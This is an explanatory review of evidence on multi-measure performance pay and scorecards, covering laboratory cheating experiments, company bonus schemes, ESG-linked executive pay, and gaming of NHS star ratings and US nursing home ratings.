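In a similar experiment on rankings, participants on performance pay did significantly worse when they saw their rank on several dimensions than when they saw a single ranking. Seeing several rankings may have led them to focus on quantity, although the researchers found no significant difference in how participants divided their attention.

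How the employer frames the evaluation can also affect what people notice. Participants who expected to be judged on how their work affected the organisation's objectives paid more attention to relevant information that was easy to miss than those who expected to be judged on their actions. This suggests that reminders can work when they are part of the evaluation. It may also help to explain why just deliberating about strategy didn't reduce surrogation, though neither experiment was designed to test that.

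### When participants can lie about their results

None of the experiments described so far shows whether people falsify less when there are more measures. Direct evidence on this is very scarce because researchers who study misreporting in the laboratory usually give participants one score and vary how their pay depends on it.

The way a pay scheme rewards performance affects how much people cheat. Cadsby, Song and Tapon, in *Are You Paying Your Employees to Cheat?*, had participants solve anagrams and report how many words they had made. Some earned a fixed rate per word, some competed for a bonus in a tournament, and some earned a bonus for reaching a target. Productivity was about the same under all three schemes, but the target produced significantly more cheating than either alternative. This held whether the researchers counted false words, pay periods with a false claim, or people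 who cheated at least once.

A made-up example shows why. Someone who has found nine words gains 50 cents by inventing a tenth if each word pays 50 cents, but $5 if reaching ten words earns a $5 bonus. The minimum levels that Kaplan and Norton proposed would create many such thresholds. Adding a measure with its own threshold may give a manager who can falsify it a new reason to cheat.

The wording of a goal can also affect how many people cheat. The IBM Center for The Business of Government cites an experiment by David Welsh and colleagues in which 61 per cent of people with an outcome goal inflated their results, compared with 44 per cent of those with a learning goal.

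In two other experiments, researchers built a laboratory workplace where they could observe both real work and attempts to manipulate performance scores. Manipulation was widespread whenever pay depended on performance. Paying everyone equally deterred it and raised total production. This supports Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a flat wage can be best, in a setting where workers could manipulate their scores as well as neglect work.

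Performance pay can also reduce lying. *Cheating for the Cause* covers three experiments on misreporting that benefits a social mission. Performance pay reduced this misreporting in a non-profit setting, in a for-profit setting, and at a conference hosted by a real charity, where participants could bring the charity larger donations by misreporting. In the for-profit setting, it didn't reduce misreporting that benefited a non-social mission.

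Reminding people of the real goal may therefore not keep them honest. Some may falsify a score because they care about the cause that benefits from it. A hospital manager who believes that a good rating will bring in money for patients might feel justified in falsifying the figures.

### Small stakes and artificial errors

Akinyele's participants received $2.50 for taking part and could earn up to $9 in total. Few people would spend an afternoon looking for a way to inflate a second score for so little money, but some would for a large annual bonus. Laboratory experiments could therefore overstate how well extra measures protect against gaming. They might also understate it, because a lie worth a few cents may seem harmless to people who would never falsify a company's accounts.

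Participants in a short experiment have little chance to discover which measures are easiest to move, while branch managers with a 17-measure bonus can learn from each payout. Single-session experiments also can't show how surrogation changes over time. Years of reports might strengthen the habit of equating the score with the goal, or a few visible failures might break it.

The errors in laboratory measures also tend to be harder to exploit than those in workplace measures. In *Performance Measurement, Expectancy and Agency Theory* (2007), researchers varied the random noise in the measure of a real task, and participants' effort didn't change. This agrees with the standard model, in which noise doesn't change how a worker responds to a given weight on the measure. But participants can't exploit random noise the way they could exploit a survey that reaches only the customers they choose.

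When an experimenter draws each measure's error independently, averaging several measures is bound to help because the errors tend to cancel out. Farrell (2002), in *Effects of Multiple Performance Measures, Multicollinearity, and Task Structure*, varied both the number of measures of an objective and the correlation between them. But the participants used the measures to make predictions, so the experiment tested how well people interpret related measures, not how they behave when those measures determine their pay.

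A test of shared blind spots would have to let participants falsify several scores with one action. In the branch example, suppose the sales score pays 0.5 per point and the experimenter adds a second score at the same rate. If the second score is the independent customer survey, the model predicts efforts of 0.5 on selling, 0.5 on service and 0.5 on falsifying. If it is the service log, which staff can falsify with the same action as the sales score, selling and service stay at 0.5 but falsifying rises to 1. An experimenter who recorded only the real work would conclude that the two measures were equally good.

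## Studies of scorecards and multi-measure pay in companies

Very few company studies of multi-measure pay observed gaming itself. Most report profits, pay formulas or managers' opinions, because company records show sales and costs much more readily than falsified figures, and researchers seldom get to decide which employees go on which plan. Companies should still be a good place to look for gaming, since staff work under a pay plan for years.

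### A scorecard in one division of a distributor

In August 2002, a heating and plumbing distributor dropped its profit bonus in only one of its British divisions. Another division kept the old bonus, so comparing the two is the closest thing to an experiment on a working scorecard. *Performance Pay and Managerial Experience in Multitask Teams* (Griffith and Neely, 2009) is the final version of the study, and their 2008 working paper describes the scheme in detail.

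Every month, the firm graded each branch on 17 measures. A green grade earned 3 points, an amber grade 1.5 and a red grade none, for a maximum of 51. In 2003 each point paid a branch worker £1, so a worker could earn up to £51 a month from the scheme, or £612 a year, about 5.1 per cent of a typical salary of £12,000. Raising one measure from amber to green added £1.50 to each worker's pay that month. The firm set aside just under £2 million for the scheme, about what the profit bonus had cost.

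A later summary, IZA World of Labor's *Multitasking at work*, gives the number of measures as 16. The missing measure is personal development, which the firm meant to include but never collected adequate data on. The working paper includes it in a diagram of the scorecard but not in the table of definitions. If branches couldn't earn points for it, the actual maximum was 48 points, or 4.8 per cent of salary.

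Five of the measures were financial, and the rest covered customers, internal operations, staff and suppliers. Branches scored better on one measure if more of their customers also bought from other branches, which gave neighbouring branches less reason to compete for the same customer.

To estimate the effect, Griffith and Neely paired each of 156 scorecard branches with the nearest branch of the other division, on average 4.5 kilometres away. The two divisions sold different products to many of the same builders, so a local slump should have hurt both members of a pair. The estimate is a difference between two differences:

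effect = (gap between the paired branches during the scheme) − (gap between them before it)

They also adjusted for the weather and national demand, because one division sold more goods for outdoor use and new buildings. The scheme ran until July 2004. The table shows the monthly change per branch, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

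| | First year of scheme | Second year of scheme | Year after suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | £8,305 (2,435) | £8,903 (4,020) | £6,916 (4,872) |
| Gross profit | £1,512 (591) | £2,565 (976) | £1,835 (1,155) |
| Labour costs | £192 (161) | £675 (261) | £933 (299) |
| Transport costs | £704 (82) | £1,014 (112) | £1,154 (119) |
| Trading profit | £771 (677) | £995 (846) | −£1,018 (932) |

The average scorecard branch sold about £152,500 of goods a month, so sales rose by between 5 and 6 per cent. The estimated gain in trading profit, which is what remains after a branch pays its running costs, was too small and uncertain to show that profit rose. In the second year, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about £660 a month to a rise of about £2,650. Griffith and Neely conclude that higher costs used up the benefit of the extra sales.

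Transport costs rose by roughly 17 per cent of an average branch's transport bill in the first year and 24 per cent in the second. Transport made up a quarter of one scorecard measure, operational efficiency, though it also affected the profit measures. Branches may have won points for sales growth and customer satisfaction by delivering more, and lost few points for the expense. Griffith and Neely don't test this explanation, but if it is right, the scorecard replaced one kind of effort distortion with another.

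The estimates may also be too pessimistic. Before August 2002, profits in the scorecard division had been falling relative to the other division's, and this relative decline stopped when the scheme began. If it would otherwise have continued, comparing profits with their earlier average understates the scheme's benefit. Transport and labour costs also stayed high after the firm suspended the scheme, so something else may have caused part of their increase.

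A more basic weakness is that there were only two divisions. Anything else that changed in one of them in August 2002 would look like an effect of the scorecard, however many branches the researchers compared. The managing director of the scorecard division was unusually keen on new management ideas and may have introduced others at the same time. The scheme also combined several changes. Branch managers had decided how to share out the old bonus, while the new one followed a fixed formula, and managers began to receive a detailed monthly report on their branch. The results therefore reflect all these changes together, not just the extra measures.

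### Jensen's objection and the experienced managers

Jensen expected scorecards to fail as incentives because they don't specify how to trade one objective off against another, although he accepted that they might provide useful information. The distributor partly addressed this with a points formula that gave each branch a single score. But the formula set its own trade-offs by awarding the same points for every measure, and employee satisfaction, stock availability and return on capital are very unlikely to be equally valuable. According to IZA World of Labor, the length of the list of measures suggests that the scorecard's designers couldn't agree on a shorter one.

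Griffith and Neely give the example of a shop worker who earns the same for sweeping the floor as for restocking the shelves, and so does whichever is easier. Similarly, one branch manager said in an interview that they looked at the monthly grades, worked on the ones they "could influence easily" and left the others.

This is the closest the study comes to observing gaming, and the behavior may have been sensible. Another manager pointed out that customers who have no cash can't pay. Focusing on measures a manager can affect is harmful only if the neglected measures mattered more and the manager could have improved them with more work.

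The scorecard seems to have worked better for experienced managers. In branches whose managers had more than ten years' experience, trading profit rose by £1,854 a month in the first year and £2,218 in the second. In the other branches it rose by only £206 and £70. The interviews suggest that experienced managers were better able to find out which customers had stopped coming. A retention score might show that 5 per cent fewer customers had come back than a year earlier, but not who they were. One experienced manager had long-serving counter staff who would mention that a regular called Brian hadn't been in lately, so the manager could act on it.

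The difference between the two groups in the second year was about £2,150, but it is fairly uncertain, with a standard error of roughly £1,200 if the groups are independent. A regression on the length of service of senior staff gives a clearer result: each extra year of service added £185 a month to the change in trading profit in the first year of the scheme and £297 in the second. But an extra year also added £261 in the year after the firm suspended the scheme. Experienced managers may have kept using what they had learned from the scorecard, or their branches may have been improving for some other reason.

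Griffith and Neely infer that the information in the scorecard mattered more than the bonus, which would mean Jensen was largely right. But every branch in the division received both the information and the bonus, so the study can't separate their effects.

The scores do seem to have reflected real differences between branches. Over the two years, branches earned between 16 and 74 per cent of the available non-financial points, and those with more points also made more profit per pound of sales (the correlation was 0.66). Among branches that had been less profitable before the scheme, those that later scored well on the non-financial measures gained about £2,600 a month in trading profit, while those that scored badly gained nothing. This pattern would be unlikely if most branches had faked their points.

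However, a local building boom could raise both customer retention and profit, regardless of the scorecard. The correlation could also hold even if a minority of branches cheated. A more direct test would check whether results cluster just above the line between amber and green, but the working paper does not report one. It also does not report whether branch managers stopped shifting their capital spending to suit the bonus, which was one of the reasons for introducing the scorecard.

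### A bank that left the weights to supervisors

Global Financial Services, a large international retail bank, gave its supervisors much more freedom. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer followed the bank's scorecard bonus plan over several years for *Subjectivity and the Weighting of Performance Measures* (2003), which Martin summarises. Supervisors ignored some scorecard measures, considered things that weren't on the scorecard, and changed their criteria from one period to the next.

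In theory, an employer who wants long-term profit should give more weight to the non-financial measures that best predict it, but the supervisors gave those measures no more weight than the rest. They favoured financial measures over non-financial ones and measures with a target over measures without one. They also gave more weight to objective results than to subjective ones among the financial and customer measures, but not among measures of strategy.

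The bias towards common measures seen in laboratory studies may have played a part, since the measures that every unit shares are usually financial. But supervisors may also have thought the non-financial scores were unreliable, or known that their own bosses cared mostly about money. The pattern of weights fits any of these explanations.

Employees complained of favouritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard. *Performance Implications of Strategic Performance Measurement in Financial Services Firms* (Ittner, Larcker and Randall, 2003) reports that the bank replaced it with an incentive plan based on revenue. The new plan was similar to the distributor's original one, since it used a narrow financial measure that left little room for complaints of favouritism.

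The complaints don't prove that supervisors had favourites, because when the criteria keep changing, employees can't easily tell a biased supervisor from a fair one who has noticed something new. In theory, uncertainty about the weights can discourage people from neglecting part of their work, but any such benefit was evidently not enough for this bank to keep the plan.

Ittner, Larcker and Meyer's main evidence is about what supervisors did with the measures, and Martin's summary mentions no gaming by the employees they rated. Those employees could still have gamed their ratings. IZA World of Labor warns that subjective evaluation gives employees a reason to spend time getting along with their evaluators instead of doing their jobs. This can raise a rating without producing anything of value, and adding measures doesn't prevent it if the supervisor can ignore them.

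Other companies have found discretion more useful. *The Role of Subjectivity in Mitigating Incentive Contracting Risks* draws on 38 interviews with managers and their subordinates in four firms. These firms used subjective judgement partly to deal with unexpected reactions to their performance measures. If staff find an unforeseen way to raise a score, a supervisor can decline to reward it, whereas a formula will keep paying until someone rewrites it. The interviews are more relevant to gaming than profit figures are, because they cover how people responded to the measures, but they don't show how often the supervisors were right.

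Supervisors may also do better if they have good measures and can use them as they see fit. In a field experiment at another bank, *Multitasking and Subjective Performance Evaluations* compared branches where managers got objective measures of their staff's performance with branches where they didn't. Access to the measures raised effort and profits. The new measures were mostly about profit, though, so the experiment provides little evidence about what happens when a bank adds customer or service measures.

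The Conversation's *There's no evidence behind the strategies banks are using to police behaviour* explains that many banks introduced scorecards to stop staff from selling customers unsuitable products to earn a bonus. The article concludes that there is no evidence to support this approach.

### Lawyers, windscreen fitters and software salespeople

An international law firm paid its partners entirely on billable hours, so they had little reason to train junior lawyers, speak at conferences or pass work to their teams. Bartel, Cardiff-Hicks and Shaw (2017), in *Incentives for Lawyers*, studied what happened when the firm cut the commission on billable hours and added a bonus for non-billable work, based on both objective and subjective measures.

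The partners put in many more non-billable hours and handed some of their billable work to other team members. Bartel writes in a review for IZA World of Labor that team members generated more profit in the short term, but the researchers couldn't estimate the long-run effect on profits.

This is good evidence that rewarding neglected work can get people to do it. Unlike the distributor study, this one recorded how people divided their time, which is a fairly direct measure of effort distortion. But recorded hours are still only a measure, and a partner can log an hour of mentoring without mentoring well. The teams' profits suggest that the partners did delegate real work, but they don't confirm that every logged hour was genuine. The firm also weakened the old incentive when it added the new one, and either change alone would have shifted time in the same direction.

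Doctors in Quebec responded similarly to a change that mainly weakened an incentive. They had been paid a fee for each service, and moved to a fixed daily amount plus a smaller fee. IZA World of Labor reports that they then provided fewer services but spent longer on each one. An employer can therefore correct some distortion of effort without adding a new measure.

In the 1990s, fitters at the glass company Safelite were installing about 2.5 windscreens in an eight-hour day, although each took only an hour or two. After the company began paying them for each windscreen, productivity rose by more than 40 per cent within a year, but the quality of the work fell. Safelite then required fitters to repair any faulty installation before they took on a new job. Fitters who rushed a job could now lose the time they needed for the next one, which made rushing less worthwhile.

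IZA World of Labor presents such changes as ways to deal with gaming, but the law firm and Safelite were both mainly dealing with neglected work. The same review includes an example of more deliberate gaming at a large software company, where salespeople earned a higher commission rate once they had closed enough deals in a quarter. Deals bunched heavily on the last day of the quarter, and discounts averaged over 35 per cent near the start and end of a quarter, compared with under 30 per cent in the middle. Manipulating the timing of deals cost the company an estimated 6 to 8 per cent of its revenue.

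Researchers can therefore find gaming in company records when they know which trick to look for. Adding a measure of discounts might have discouraged this trick, since salespeople would have been penalized for cutting prices to meet a deadline. Adding a measure of the number of customers would probably have made it worse, because each rushed deal would have raised two scores. The study didn't test either addition.

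### Second and third bonuses at car dealerships

A survey of US car dealerships provides some evidence on whether employers consider the risk of manipulation when choosing additional performance measures. For *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives*, Gibbs, Merchant and colleagues (2004) sent questionnaires to 1,203 dealerships in 1999 and received 1,057 replies from owners and managers at 326 of them. Most managers earned at least one formula-based bonus. About a quarter earned a second, based on another measure, and about a tenth earned a third. Some also received a discretionary bonus, which depended on a superior's judgement.

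The managers rated each measure from 1 to 5 on several questions, including how much it encouraged cooperation with other departments and how much it motivated them to manipulate it to reach a target. Gibbs and colleagues then looked at whether these ratings predicted the size of the bonuses.

Dealerships don't seem to have avoided measures that were easy to manipulate. The main bonus usually depended on some version of profit, and managers rated its measure as more tempting to manipulate than the measures behind their other bonuses. When the temptation was greater, the main bonus was not smaller by a statistically significant amount.

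Managers had larger second and third bonuses when the measures behind them were less tempting to manipulate than the measure behind the main bonus, and also when those added measures did more to encourage cooperation. If a manager had earned a large main bonus on an easily manipulated measure, the discretionary bonus tended to be smaller, as if the owner had taken some of the money back. Managers also expected missing a target on such a measure to do more harm to their promotions, pay rises and job security. This makes sense, because someone who misses a target that is easy to fake has probably done very badly.

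Nearly all the main bonuses paid a commission that grew with results, while second and third bonuses were much more likely to pay a lump sum or to start only above a minimum level. Gibbs and colleagues suggest that lump sums get managers to do at least some work on tasks, such as safety, where further improvement soon stops being worth the effort. But the anagram experiments showed that a lump sum for reaching a target can also encourage people to lie about reaching it.

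The researchers observed how pay was designed and what managers thought of their own measures, but they didn't record any actual manipulation. Gibbs and colleagues recognise that managers may rate a measure as more tempting to manipulate simply because more money depends on it. That could explain why managers rated the main measure so badly. But it would also have made the measures behind large second and third bonuses seem more tempting, so it can't explain why managers rated those measures as less tempting.

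The survey shows reasonably well how owners respond to the threat of manipulation, but not how effective their response is. Even a count of falsified sales would be hard to interpret, because owners may add a second bonus where cheating is already common.

### More measures at 140 financial firms

Ittner, Larcker and Randall asked whether companies that measure more things do better. In November 1999 they surveyed American financial firms, such as banks and insurers, and got usable answers from 140 of the 600 they approached. Executives answered questions about ten areas of performance, including short-term financial results, customers, employees and the environment. For each area, they said how well their firm measured performance, whether it set goals, and how much it used the measures for purposes such as evaluating managers and choosing investments.

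Ittner and colleagues averaged these ratings into an index of measurement diversity and compared it with the firms' results. Firms with a higher index had higher stock returns over one year but not over three, and their return on assets and sales growth were no better. The researchers also compared each firm with others that had a similar strategy or regarded the same things as important to their success. In these comparisons, firms that measured more than their peers had higher stock returns over both one and three years, and firms that measured less did not have detectably lower returns.

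This result is encouraging for the scorecard if it means that the market rewards firms for using a wide range of measures. But the researchers tested many combinations of measures and outcomes, and found that firms that measured more than peers with similar priorities had slower sales growth. Well-run firms may also have both higher returns and better measurement, without one causing the other. The index doesn't count measures, so a firm could raise its score by measuring the same ten areas more accurately, without adding an eleventh.

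The results for balanced scorecards specifically were worse. About 20 per cent of the firms said they used one. Their executives were more satisfied with how their firms measured performance, but the firms had a lower return on assets than the others and no better stock returns. Among the 94 firms that had made no major changes to their measurement in the previous two years, scorecard users were no more satisfied than the rest, so the higher satisfaction seems to have come from firms that had recently overhauled their systems.

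This may be partly because many of the firms had scorecards mostly in name. Firms with scorecards relied on customer, innovation and process measures no more than other firms did, and 77 per cent of those with scorecards made little or no use of a model of how their measures affected one another. The survey is therefore a weak test of the full method that Kaplan and Norton recommend, though it is reasonable evidence of what companies do when they adopt it.

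The survey had no questions about gaming. This limits what its satisfaction ratings can show, because executives might be pleased with a scorecard on which every score is rising without knowing why. Ittner and colleagues point out that their results raise doubts about the many surveys that use satisfaction as evidence that a measurement system works.

### Environmental and social targets in executive pay

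Companies have increasingly tied executives' pay to environmental, social and governance (ESG) targets, such as cutting carbon emissions or improving safety. According to The Deal (2024), 12 per cent of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had a comparable target in 2004, and 63 per cent had one by the 2023 reporting season.

Badawi and Bartlett (2024), in *ESG Overperformance*, used these companies' annual pay disclosures to measure how often executives missed, met or exceeded their targets. Badawi and Bartlett found that executives received the ESG awards at "remarkably high rates" and met ESG targets more reliably than financial ones. The kind of target may be part of the reason. The financial targets were nearly always firm numbers tied to measures such as revenue and profit, according to a summary of the paper by *ESG Metrics* (2024).

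A high success rate could mean that executives worked hard on these goals, that boards set easy targets, or that the targets were worded so loosely that almost any result counted. Badawi and Bartlett checked the results against an outside measure, the companies' ESG scores. According to Ana Albuquerque (2025), who discussed their paper at a conference, companies that met their ESG targets showed no real improvement in those scores. Meeting the targets was also associated with weak corporate governance and with shareholder opposition in votes on executive pay.

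This looks more like the result of lenient boards than of hard-working executives. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an ESG score covers so many subjects that a company could make progress on one, such as workplace injuries, without changing its score much. It also isn't direct evidence of gaming. Executives who collect a bonus for meeting an easy target haven't falsified anything, and they have gamed the plan only if they helped make the target easy.

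Some of the pattern may be specific to American annual bonuses. In *ESG metrics and executive pay* (2025), the pay consultancy WTW finds that ESG targets paid out about as well as financial ones on average, except in North American short-term plans, where they paid notably more. These are largely the plans that Badawi and Bartlett studied. WTW also finds that targets boards assess qualitatively tend to pay more than numerical ones, and acknowledges that this could raise questions about their objectivity.

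*Implicit versus explicit contracting in executive compensation for environmental and social performance* (2024) argues that environmental and social targets are often vague and easily gamed, but that the remedy depends on the goal. It hypothesizes that a formal target should work better for measurable goals, such as emissions, while a board's judgement may work at least as well for community involvement or talent development.

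Adding an ESG target also makes executives' performance pay less sensitive to the share price. Gómez's *The Hidden Trade-Off in ESG Incentives* describes a study of more than 5,500 executives at 735 American companies between 2008 and 2023. Before a company added an ESG measure, a 5 per cent rise in the share price typically increased an executive's performance pay by about $100,000. Afterwards, the same rise increased it by about $80,000. Adding another financial measure had no such effect.

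The reduction was larger in plans with more ESG measures, at roughly 31 per cent on the same baseline with two or three measures and 37 per cent with four or more. It came mainly from vague measures. Financial incentives didn't change detectably when companies added an ESG measure with explicit benchmarks and clearly reported payouts.

This is close to what Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend when part of the job is hard to measure. Gómez therefore regards the change as sensible design, and points out that executives' total pay didn't rise. But if ESG targets are almost always met, replacing share-linked pay with ESG pay makes the same total pay much less risky. Executives who dislike risk would welcome that even if they didn't care about the environment.

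The companies' ESG ratings improved in this study, which appears to conflict with Badawi and Bartlett's results. But the improvement was only 0.3 points, compared with an average rating of 60, and may be too small to detect in a study of a single year.

Emissions are a better test than ratings, because a company can't reduce them just by describing itself well. IESE's *ESG-linked executive pay* summarises a study of nearly 4,400 companies in 21 countries that links ESG pay to lower carbon emissions, though not to higher profits or share prices in the short term. Companies that already planned to cut their emissions may have been the most likely to adopt ESG pay, so the pay may not have caused the cuts. A company can also lower its own emissions by selling a polluting plant to a buyer that keeps it running. An emissions target would reward that sale, and so would a profit target if the price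 was good.

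## Public ratings of hospitals and nursing homes

Company records seldom show who has gamed a measure. Gaming is easier to detect in public ratings of health care, because patients, auditors and insurers often have their own records of the same events. England's National Health Service (NHS) rated hospitals and ambulance services from zero to three stars between 2001 and 2005, and the US government rates nursing homes from one to five stars. Both systems combine many measures into a single grade, and some organisations under each reported better results than their patients got.

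### How England awarded its stars

The government rated about 600 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulance services and other care, on about 50 kinds of target (Bevan and Hood, *What's Measured Is What Matters*, 2006). A few were key targets, mainly for waiting times, and the rest formed what the government called a balanced scorecard.

In 2001 the health secretary called the 12 hospitals with no stars the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that in the final year of the star ratings, an ambulance trust received two penalty points for narrowly missing a key target and six for missing it badly. A trust with four points got one star, and a trust with six or more got none.

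The hardest key target was to reach 75 per cent of "category A" calls, those that may be immediately life-threatening, within eight minutes. A trust below 65 per cent got no stars, however well it did on everything else, while a trust on 65 per cent got only two penalty points. A trust also needed good scorecard results to earn the third star, but the rules for this were so complicated that trusts struggled to understand why their grade had changed.

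The star ratings worked more like the minimum levels that Kaplan and Norton proposed than like a weighted sum of 50 measures. Chief executives who wanted to keep their jobs had to deal with the key targets first. Until the final year, the value of a trust's scorecard result also depended on how other trusts did, so no trust could tell in advance how much an improvement would count toward its rating.

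### Ambulances and the eight-minute target

Ambulance response times show how much the key targets mattered, because some of the standards were key targets, one was on the scorecard and one didn't count towards the ratings. The ratings first covered ambulance trusts in 2002. The table shows how many trusts met each standard, out of 32 in the first year and 31 after that. The longer time limit was 14 minutes for urban trusts and 19 for rural ones.

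| Standard | Place in the rating | 2000–01 | 2001–02 | 2002–03 | 2003–04 | 2004–05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% of category A calls within 8 minutes | Key target | 3 | 13 | 17 | 22 | 26 |
| 95% of category A calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Key target | 19 | 24 | 22 | 21 | 25 |
| 95% of other emergency calls within 14 or 19 minutes | Scorecard | 13 | 18 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| 75% of other emergency calls within 8 minutes | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

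The number of trusts that met the eight-minute target rose from 3 to 26. The number that met the scorecard target fell from 18 in 2001–02 to 11 two years later. Seven trusts met the scorecard target in the first half of 2004–05, when it no longer applied.

The government wanted some of this shift, since it had introduced the categories so that ambulances would reach the most urgent cases first. Some trusts also clearly improved their service. London rose from 40 per cent to 75.1 per cent after overhauling its planning and management. But trusts also allegedly moved ambulances from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more calls within eight minutes, and staff complained that a response in 8.01 minutes counted as a failure even if the crew saved the patient.

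Other trusts changed the records. The Commission for Health Improvement, then the health inspectorate, plotted each trust's calls by response time. Normally the number of calls tails off gradually after the peak, but in about a third of trusts it dropped suddenly at eight minutes, as if someone had moved calls from just above the limit to just below it. To test this, the inspectors used the number of calls that took between seven and eight minutes to predict how many should have taken between eight and nine. In most of the suspicious cases, the recorded number fell outside the predicted range. At one trust the numbers jumped at every whole minute because staff had rounded the times.

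The inspectors estimated that the most dramatic "corrections" raised a trust's score by at most 6 per cent, while trusts' scores had improved by up to 20 per cent since 1999. Bevan and Hamblin conclude that most of the improvement was real.

That limit covers only altered times, though. Trusts also decided which emergency calls were category A, and the share ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent. Suppose a trust reaches 70 of its 100 category A calls within eight minutes. If the control room moves seven of the late calls to category B, for serious but less urgent cases, the trust's score rises to 70 out of 93, or 75.3 per cent, and it meets the target. If the ambulances took ten minutes to reach those seven patients, the calls also count as successes in category B, where the limit is at least 14 minutes, so both scores improve even though no ambulance arrived sooner.

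A second target doesn't reveal that calls have been reclassified if both targets rely on the same control-room log, much as the sales score and the service log didn't reveal false entries in the branch example. Staff at many ambulance trusts alleged that colleagues reclassified calls in this way, but the inspectors found hard evidence at only one. A government audit in 2006 found that 6 of the 31 trusts had recorded response times inaccurately, and that some had changed the urgency of calls after the job was done.

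Exposure didn't always stop the practice either. The inspectors had identified Wiltshire's ambulance service as one of the worst offenders, but its control-room staff were still altering records up to three years later, after at least two changes of leadership. Between April 2005 and July 2006 they changed the response times of nearly 600 category A calls.

Bevan and Hamblin suggest adding a measure of patient outcomes, such as how many people in cardiac arrest regained a heartbeat. If recorded response times improved but no more hearts restarted, that would be a reason to inspect the log. This check could work nationally, but it might be slow to reveal cheating at one trust. In a Scottish study they cite, 6 per cent of cardiac arrest patients survived to leave hospital, and the researchers estimated that reaching them within eight or even five minutes would raise this only to 8 to 10 per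 cent.

### Emergency departments, doctors and eye clinics

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. Official figures for 2004–05 show that they did this for 96 per cent of patients, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had spent less than four hours in the emergency department. Two years earlier, the survey figure was 69 per cent. Patients may misjudge how long they waited, but there is no obvious reason why their accuracy would have changed in two years. The survey therefore suggests that waits did get shorter, but that the official figures overstated how many patients were dealt with in time.

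Bevan and Hood describe how hospitals met the four-hour target. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations while the government was measuring waits. Others left patients in ambulances outside until the department was sure it could see them within four hours, because the wait was only counted once they came in. Those ambulances couldn't answer other calls, so the gaming could worsen another trust's response times. A separate target said that emergency patients must have a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and calling them beds.

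Family doctors had to offer an appointment within 48 hours. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that many practices had responded by refusing to book anything further ahead, which apparently surprised him. This anecdote doesn't show how many practices did so, but they had an incentive to, because an appointment booked a week ahead, even at the patient's request, could only harm their score.

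The worst documented harm came from neglecting work that no target covered. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments. Over two years, 25 patients lost their sight as a result, and the true number is probably higher.

Most of the 50 measures also gave little information about whether treatment worked. Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between hospitals' stars and the clinical quality of their adult intensive care. A department could be scandalously bad in a hospital with three stars or excellent in one with none. Having so many measures didn't prevent this, because good data on the results of treatment were expensive to collect and often didn't exist.

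### When the criteria were secret

In the first two years, trusts learned the criteria only shortly before the ratings came out. After that, the government published the criteria in advance. In theory, keeping the weights secret can stop people from concentrating on whatever raises their score most, so the change looks like a good chance to see whether gaming increased.

That comparison isn't possible because nobody audited the data systematically in either period, and most evidence of gaming surfaced by chance or through separate inquiries. In 2001, auditors reported that nine trusts had wrongly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patients' records. At three of them this had gone on for three years or more, so it had started before the star ratings existed. In the second half of 2002, other auditors spot-checked 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting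 at three. The ambulance inspectors' figure of about a third is hard to compare with these because it comes from a different kind of trust and a different measure and test.

The criteria were also only partly secret, because the eight-minute target dated from 1996 and hospital managers could easily guess that waiting times would count.

Bevan and Hood think that publishing the details made gaming worse. They suggest making assessments less predictable, like a speed camera that drivers know about but that may be switched off. This is a reasonable way to deal with a hospital that brings in extra staff for one week of measurement. It would do less about a control room that corrects every late call, because those corrections help whenever the government looks at the figures. They also recommend more auditing and unannounced visits, which would address that problem more directly.

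### England compared with Wales

The best argument for the star ratings is that waits fell in England but not in the rest of the UK. In March 2003, according to Bevan and Hood, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland 10 per cent of people on the list had waited that long, in Wales 16 per cent and in Northern Ireland 22 per cent. Those three countries had targets too, but they didn't rank hospitals publicly or threaten managers' jobs.

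Funding was increasing in all four countries, and LSE's *Improving public services through ambitious targets and tough sanctions for failure* describes funding and goals as broadly similar, so money is unlikely to explain the gap. Gaming probably doesn't explain all of it either. English hospitals had more reason to falsify their waiting lists than Welsh ones, but auditors found deliberate misreporting at only three of 41 trusts, which seems too little to explain a difference of 16 percentage points. Scotland left many waiting patients out of its published statistics, so its true figures were worse.

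There was a similar gap between ambulance services in England and Wales. England met the eight-minute target on average from 2003. Wales missed the same target, lowered it to 65 per cent and then to 60, and still missed it. Auditors checked whether different definitions of category A calls explained the gap and found that English rules would have changed the number of such calls in Wales by only 0.6 per cent. The Welsh service also spent more per person than rural services in England.

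Bevan had been a director at the inspectorate and had worked on the ratings, and Hamblin carried out the analysis of ambulance times described above, so neither was a detached observer. But they report the gaming in detail, and Bevan and Hood admit that they can't say how much of the improvement was genuine. LSE concludes that tough targets work when a measure is accurate and hard to manipulate. Its example, ambulance response times, is an odd choice given how many trusts altered them.

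The comparison is evidence that public shame and the risk of dismissal get managers to act. It is weak evidence on whether 50 measures are better than five, because Wales and Scotland also had plenty of measures. Critics called Scotland's framework too complex. According to LSE, Scotland later matched England's performance by holding managers more firmly to their targets.

### Published and unpublished measures in US nursing homes

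In 2002 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs public health insurance for older and poorer Americans, began publishing some measures of nursing home quality. It did not publish others that its inspection programme also tracked. According to a study described by IZA World of Labor, quality then improved on the published measures and fell significantly on the unpublished ones.

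The figures came from inspections, so false reports by the homes are an unlikely explanation. The homes seem to have moved staff and money to what families could see, which is effort distortion. The researchers didn't have enough data to say whether residents were worse off overall. If the published measures covered what matters most, the shift may have helped residents.

*Health Care Providers and the Public Reporting of Nursing Home Quality* lists earlier studies of the website that also found real gains. In these studies, homes used fewer physical restraints and residents had less pain after publication began, largely because the homes took steps to improve care.

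CMS gives each nursing home an overall rating of one to five stars, based on state inspections, staffing levels and 15 quality measures. Homes used to report their own staffing levels, but these now come from payroll data. Most of the quality measures still depend on the homes' own assessments of residents.

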